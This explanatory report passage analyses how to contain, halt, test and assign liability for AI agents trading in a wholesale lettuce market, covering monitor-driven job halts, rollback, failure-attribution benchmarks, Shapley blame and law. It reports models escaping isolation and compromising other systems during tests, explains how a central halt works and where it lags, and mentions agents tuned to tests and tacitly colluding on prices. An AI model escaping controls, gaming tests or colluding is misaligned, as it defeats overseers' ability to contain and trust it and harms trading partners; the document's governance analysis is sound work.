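Isolation limits the damage by cutting agents off from outside systems. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose separating agent markets from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and letting agents get outside data only through approved connections. They acknowledge that full isolation makes a market less realistic and less useful. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues use the term "permeability" for how much events inside a market can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

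A market for real lettuce can't be fully isolated, because somebody has to deliver the lettuce and pay for it. But the operator can limit the market's connections to the outside. Agents could read a copy of the weather forecast instead of browsing the web, and payments could go out only twice a day, after a check. The operator still shouldn't assume that isolation will hold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got past the controls isolating them during internal tests and compromised another company's systems.

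### Undoing what agents have done

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state. It works best inside one organisation, which can save its agents' memories and files at regular intervals. If the grocery chain's stock agent starts treating a false delivery record as true, the chain can restore the version saved before the mistake. It also has to restore or correct the other agents that used the record, or they may pass the error back to the stock agent.

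Restoring an agent's memory does not change what has happened outside the agent. If the buying agent ordered 400 lettuces after its memory was saved, the restored agent won't remember the order and may place it again. A supplier that has learned the chain's price limit will still know it. So after a rollback, the agent should compare its memory with the market's log before it acts.

Deals with other companies need a cancellation period agreed in advance. With a 15-minute period, the operator could cancel a batch of orders caused by an obvious fault. But if buyers could cancel for any reason, they would reserve lettuce and back out whenever the price fell. Limiting cancellations to proven faults prevents this, though someone then has to decide quickly what counts as proof.

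### Central halts and what they can break

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that the company built for its own research. The system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model examines another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because this software temporarily stores permissions instead of looking them up each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

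The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the problem. If 500 agents each make an offer every five seconds, they make 3,500 more offers in those 35 seconds, before the halt takes full effect. Refusing further output also doesn't recall emails or reverse payments that agents have already sent.

If Control Room itself fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until it recovers. This is a sensible default for research, where an interruption mainly delays work. In a food market, the operator would do better to block new automated deals but let lorries deliver what the agents have already bought.

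Even a halt that works as intended can break things:

- A buying agent may have paid for a lorry but not yet confirmed the lettuce it was meant to carry.
- A supplier's agent may treat a halted buyer's silence as a refusal and sell the pallet to someone else.
- Sub-agents may keep working after the agent that started them has stopped.
- When trading resumes, hundreds of agents may act on old prices at the same moment.

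The operator can reduce these problems by having two separate orders, "start nothing new" and "stop everything". Under the first, agents complete or cancel the deals they have begun. The second is for cases where continuing would do more damage than leaving deals half-finished, such as when a hidden instruction is spreading from agent to agent. Before trading resumes, each agent should fetch current prices and check its open orders, and the operator should readmit the agents in small groups. The operator should practise all this in the joint trial, because an untested halt can also fail.

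OpenAI can stop its research models because it controls the computers they run on. No one has that control across organisations. The market operator can suspend a supplier's agent from its platform, but the agent may keep making deals by email from the supplier's own computers. The AI Village banned o3 for repeatedly spreading false information, but the ban applied only there. A company that makes models could cut off a customer's access, but it may not know which customer is causing the trouble, and it can't switch off an open model that someone has downloaded.

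The best available substitute is a contract. The operator could require every supplier and retailer to name a person who can stop its agents, keep that person reachable during trading hours and act within, say, five minutes of a request. The operator could use unannounced drills to check compliance. Without such a contract, the grocery chain can stop only its own agent.

### Wider permissions for agents that pass tests

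Companies usually assess a system once, before they deploy it, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. An alternative that combines testing and stopping is to give an agent more freedom as evidence about it accumulates, much as an apprentice's responsibilities grow with their record. Reid and colleagues raise this as an open question.

In the wholesale market, a new buying agent might begin by suggesting orders for a person to approve. It could then place orders of up to $500 by itself, and later orders of up to $5,000. At each step, it would have to pass tests with problems such as missing replies, misleading messages and a sudden shortage. The operator could also require a number of similar orders without a serious error. After 300 such orders, the operator could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%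 would take about 3,000 orders without a serious error.

This approach limits how much an untested agent can lose. But a clean record with small orders is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, where suppliers have more reason to mislead it. A developer may also tune an agent to the tests, so the operator should keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly. The comparison with an apprentice is also imperfect because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable, so a person or company still has to take responsibility for each promotion. And small grocers may struggle to pay for the tests, which could leave their agents with narrower permissions than the grocery chain's.

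The most serious objection is that test results become outdated. Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs retesting after a software update, because the update can disrupt how other agents interact with it. If 100 agents each receive an update every 90 days, the market changes more than once a day on average, and repeating the joint trial after every update would be impossible. An agent that passed its tests in March may face a largely different population by June, even if it has not been updated itself.

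A workable compromise is to run a short set of standard scenarios after each update, repeat the joint trial every few months, and give every test result an expiry date. If its market-wide measures shift or many agents change models at once, the operator could repeat the trial early and lower everyone's spending limits until the trial is done. The grocery chain's $5,000 limit could fall even if its own agent hasn't changed, because that limit was based on tests against suppliers' agents that are no longer there.

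## Finding the cause of harm and who must answer for it

Some bad deals will get past any set of tests and limits, and someone then has to bear the loss. Suppose the grocery chain needs 400 lettuces for Thursday and 4,800 arrive. The market's log shows five steps:

1. The chain's stock agent reports a shortage of 400 lettuces.
2. The chain's buying agent asks a supplier's selling agent for 400 crates.
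3. The selling agent offers 400 crates of 12 lettuces, at $1.35 a lettuce.
4. The chain's budget agent approves the order because the total, $6,480, is within the weekly limit.
5. The buying agent accepts the offer.

The chain can't use the extra 4,400 lettuces, which cost it $5,940. An investigator has to establish which step caused the loss, which agent took that step, and which person or organisation is responsible. The buying agent took step 2, which looks like the cause. It's still unclear who should pay, because a software company built the agent and rents it to the chain, the agent runs on an AI developer's model, the chain gave the agent permission to spend, and the market operator let through an order twelve times the size the chain needed.

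### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before the error stay as they were, and the later steps adjust to the correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is then decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0.

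If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the lettuce deal, correcting the request at step 2 would have prevented the loss, but so would the budget agent noticing the quantity and refusing at step 4. Under this definition, the cause is step 2.

Treating the earliest error as the cause is a convention, and an investigator could instead blame the agent whose job was to catch the mistake. On that view, the budget agent caused the loss if its job included checking quantities, but not if its only job was to check the total against the limit. Which agent is to blame therefore depends partly on the duties that people gave each agent beforehand, so a deploying organisation should write those duties down.

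### Tracing a failure

The most direct method is to read the record backwards from the harm, comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. This separates the agent that introduced an error from those that repeated it. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly worked out that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. In the lettuce deal, the stock agent wrote "lettuces" and the buying agent wrote "crates", so the error entered at step 2.

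Reading is slow, however. Three experts took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per run, to find the decisive errors in the 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their first judgements as uncertain.

An investigator can instead replay the run with one step changed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps everything before a chosen step, lets the agent make that one decision again, and then runs the rest forward many times. If the outcome improves much more often than chance would explain, the decision mattered. With invented numbers, replaying the lettuce deal might give these results:

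| Step the agent decides again | Oversized orders in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1. Stock report | 5 |
| 2. Request to the supplier | 5 |
| 3. Supplier's offer | 70 |
| 4. Budget approval | 70 |
| 5. Acceptance | 100 |

The stock report was correct, but it looks as important as the request because every rerun from step 1 also repeats step 2, where the buying agent usually gets the unit right. To avoid blaming early steps this way, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still clearly helps. Here that is step 4, since the budget agent catches the error in 30 of 100 reruns. Under the earliest-error rule, it would be step 2. Neither choice is wrong, because the error entered at step 2 and step 4 was the last real chance to stop it. The chain might therefore fix how the buying agent handles units and also tell the budget agent to check quantities.

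*ReplayRCA* (2026) adds a useful control by replaying the agent's original action as well as the corrected one. Otherwise, an investigator could credit the correction with a success that came from random variation later in the run. The paper also cautions that an action whose correction would have fixed the outcome is not necessarily the earliest cause.

Shah tested the method on artificial cases with a known cause and left out real tools that have side effects. Real deals are harder to replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services among the obstacles. In a market, another obstacle is that the selling agent runs on the supplier's computers. The investigator could reuse the supplier's recorded replies, but these include no reply to the request for 400 lettuces that the buying agent should have sent.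 The operator could require both companies to keep a working copy of their agents for, say, 30 days after each deal.

The method that takes the least work is to give a language model the log and ask it to find the fault, but the model doesn't test whether a different decision would have changed the outcome. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should claim an agent acted because of something in its history without rerunning the same agent from the same saved state with only that part of the history changed. By this standard, the language model's answer is a hypothesis that investigators still need to test with such a rerun.

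### How often models find the right agent and step

Zhang and colleagues turned their 184 annotated failures, from 127 multi-agent systems, into a test called Who&When. They tried three ways of asking GPT-4o which agent and which step caused each failure: showing it the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. Showing the whole log worked best for finding the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and going step by step worked best for finding the step, at 14.2%. On short logs, a model shown the whole log found the right step about 13% of the time, worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

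Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives current models the same task directly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which later steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how each suspicious step affected the rest. BLADE checks whether each agent faithfully used the information it received.

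| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best methods of 2025 | 184 natural failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Short natural failures | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Long natural failures | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| BLADE | Long natural failures | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 184 natural failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
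| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 300 runs with an inserted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The 82.1% for Claude Opus 5 is imprecise because the percentages imply a test set of only 28 long runs, so one more correct answer would add 3.6 points.

The figures for inserted errors are weak evidence about real disputes. They come from Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by inserting a single error into a successful run, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. Such errors are much easier to find. When Deng and colleagues simply showed GLM-5.2 the whole log, it found the right step in 17.9% of natural failures and 69.7% of those with inserted errors. Guo and colleagues also found that, in 636 of 811 runs from one system, a mismatch between two parts of the log revealed the inserted step. They removed this clue before testing BLADE. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple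 predictors that never compare one step with another can match or beat GPT-4.1 on tests like these.

A model's internal activations may contain more information about failures than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small model, Qwen 7B. The classifier identified the faulty step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14.3%. This method requires access to the model's internals and labelled failures to train the classifier.

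For now, a market operator could reasonably use these methods to decide where an investigator should look first, but not to decide who pays. At DeFA's accuracy on natural failures, the operator would blame the wrong agent in 28 of every 100 disputes. The real error rate could be higher, because the agents in Who&When worked together on a shared task, whereas a supplier in a dispute has a reason to make its log misleading. The methods are more reliable for finding patterns across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified which agent in one system made the most decisive errors overall. BLADE cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs, so an operator could afford to scan every failed deal each month and see whose agents keep causing failures.

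### Harm without a decisive contributor

Sometimes no single correction would have prevented the harm. Suppose a grower sends a lorry to market and three retailers' agents wrongly cancel their orders that morning. A cancels 600 lettuces, and B and C cancel 300 each. The grower can resell up to 500, but loses $6,000 on the trip if more are cancelled. It would have lost the money even if any one agent had kept its order, because A alone cancelled 600 and B and C together cancelled another 600. A test that assigns responsibility only for an error whose correction would have prevented the loss would therefore find nobody responsible.

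The opposite problem arises when two mistakes cause harm only in combination. Correcting either one prevents the harm, so each looks fully responsible, and the blame adds up to 200%.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, handles both cases. It considers every order in which the contributions could have occurred and averages how much each one adds to the loss:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)],

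where S is the group of agents that come before agent i in a given order, and v is the loss that a group's actions would cause by themselves. The three cancellations can occur in six orders. A's takes the total past 500 in four of them, B's in one and C's in one. A's share of the loss is therefore $4,000, and B and C owe $1,000 each. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing rewards within a team of agents in the same way, with negative values for agents that made the result worse.

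Ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so Shah estimates the values from a random sample. In an artificial case where two steps had to fail together, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, while the true value was about 0.455 for each.

A retailer can lower its Shapley share by splitting its orders among several agents. If A had used two agents with 300 lettuces each, there would have been four equal cancellations, and A would owe half the loss, $3,000 instead of $4,000. The operator should therefore calculate shares per principal, not per agent. A Shapley value also measures contribution, not fault. If the market's rules allowed all three cancellations, it isn't obvious that anyone but the grower, who took the risk of a busy morning, should pay.

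There are simpler ways to share a loss. The operator could divide it in proportion to the number of lettuces each retailer cancelled, which is easier to explain and gives shares of $3,000, $1,500 and $1,500. It could make each retailer liable for the whole amount and let whoever pays recover the rest from the others. That protects the grower if one retailer is bankrupt, but the grower will always pursue the largest chain. Or the operator could pay for such losses from a fund financed by a small levy on every trader. A fund compensates the grower quickly without anyone having to prove a cause, but it weakens each retailer's reason to avoid cancelling unless those with a bad record pay a higher levy.

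### Developer, deploying organisation, platform or user

The case for holding the deploying organisation responsible is that it chose the agent, set its spending limit, profits from its deals and can switch it off. It is also the party that others can find, if the market has registered it. Courts and legislators have mostly taken this approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. The main difficulty with holding deployers responsible is that some of them, such as a small grocer, can't inspect the agent they rent or the model underneath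 it.

Developers know their systems best, and one correction can protect every customer. If a buying agent confuses crates with lettuces for all thirty grocers who use it, it makes more sense to hold the developer responsible than to have each grocer discover the fault separately. But the developer can't foresee every use, and a grocer's instructions may have caused the mistake. If developers had to pay for every bad deal, they would probably restrict their agents heavily or charge much more.

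The platform's operator can see things that no single trader can, such as three retailers cancelling on the same grower. It can also block an order twelve times the usual size. This supports holding the operator responsible for checks that it promised to make or could make cheaply. If it had to pay for every loss, it would become an insurer and pass the cost on to careful traders.

When the instructions were wrong, responsibility falls most naturally on the user who gave them. If the chain's manager had typed "400 crates", the agents would have done exactly what they should. But users often can't supervise an agent that takes hundreds of steps. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, doubts that governance can always be left to end users, so suppliers may have to build in controls before deployment.

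It helps to separate who compensates the injured party from who bears the cost in the end. In the lettuce deal, the supplier delivered what the buying agent ordered, so the chain should normally pay the supplier without waiting to resolve its dispute with the software company. The chain could then recover some of the $5,940 from the software company if the unit error was a known fault, and bear the rest because its own budget agent had no instruction to check quantities.

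### Whether a group of agents can be responsible

In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List argues that a suitably organised group can itself be an agent. The group must have goals, a representation of its environment, and the ability to act on that environment in pursuit of its goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square doesn't, even if it shows patterns that no individual intended.

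List developed the idea with companies and states in mind and sees a parallel with AI. Organizations and AI systems can both cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular person, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Corporate liability fills this gap for companies, since a company can owe compensation even if none of its managers or employees is individually liable.

By List's conditions, a wholesale market full of competing agents looks more like the crowd. The grocery chain's stock, buying and budget agents come closer to being a group agent, because they share records and a goal. But treating them as a group agent would add little, because the chain already owns them and can pay for harm they cause. The idea would matter most when agents with different owners begin to act together, or when agents have no identifiable owner.

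A group of AI agents is hard to hold liable because it usually has no money of its own and can disperse before anyone brings a claim. List points out that a court can take a company's assets, and asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. If the law made the group liable without requiring it to hold capital or insurance, the companies behind it could use it to avoid liability themselves. Franklin mentions that Argentina's government has considered recognising AI-run corporations. Such a corporation would fill the responsibility gap only if it had enough assets to pay for the harm it might do.

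### The law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction has a complete law on interactions between AI agents, so existing laws and voluntary guidance cover parts of the problem.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide AI systems and those who deploy them. Its duties for high-risk systems include human oversight, logging and monitoring. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties from August 2026, the date many papers still give, to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that buys lettuce probably falls into neither group. The Act also mainly sets safety duties backed by fines, and doesn't set out how to compensate a retailer for a bad deal.

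The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does deal with compensation. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But only individuals can claim, for harms such as injury or damage to personal property, so the grocery chain could not claim its $5,940.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should consider, among other things, a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems when they identify serious risks. This provision applies to the company that made the model, but not to the supplier whose agent fixes prices or the operator of the market.

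In Britain, the ICO said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. Its *Data protection and privacy risks* rejects the idea that describing these systems as having "agency" makes them conscious. On 8 October, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. It is harder to determine which organisation is the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and which is only a processor acting on the controller's behalf. If the chain's agent gives a driver's phone number to a supplier's agent, each company might claim that the other made the decision.

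The ICO opened a call for evidence on the same day, which closed on 20 November and covered six themes, including accountability and automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, notes that the document creates no binding rules but will inform a statutory code, which the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law.

Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to set limits before deployment on what an agent can do, make named people accountable, require human approval at important points, and give users the information and training they need to act responsibly. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

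Singapore's Court of Appeal also decided a case that resembles a bad deal between agents, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs could only do what their code determined. That test is hard to apply to a selling agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote its response to an order for 400 crates.

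### Competition law without an agreement

High prices alone do not break the main cartel laws in the US and the EU. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers only contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the EU treaty covers only agreements, decisions by associations of companies and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A company is allowed to watch a rival's prices and match them on its own initiative. If two selling agents separately learn to hold lettuce at $1.60, their owners have probably not broken either law, even though retailers pay as much as they would to a cartel.

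The position changes if the agents exchange messages and settle on a price. The messages could be evidence of an agreement, and a supplier that let its agent set prices would struggle to argue that the agreement wasn't its own. It is less certain whether it matters that no employee knew of the agreement.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Eturas* (2016). A Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message through its internal system saying it would cap their online discounts, and then changed the software to apply the cap. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. Sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew of it. If a market operator's message about prices reaches only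 a supplier's AI agent, a court would have to decide whether the supplier knew of it.

### Who answered for agents that left their tests

In 2026, agents being tested at several organisations got past their restrictions, and some reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stan reports that the ICO made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web.

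Regulators questioned the organisations that ran the tests and deployments, and did not accept the agents' autonomy as a defence. However, an enquiry does not establish fault. These cases were also relatively simple because OpenAI and Anthropic had each built the model and were running the agent, so no regulator had to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate deploying organisation. A regulator would have to do that if the grocery chain's rented buying agent broke into a supplier's system.
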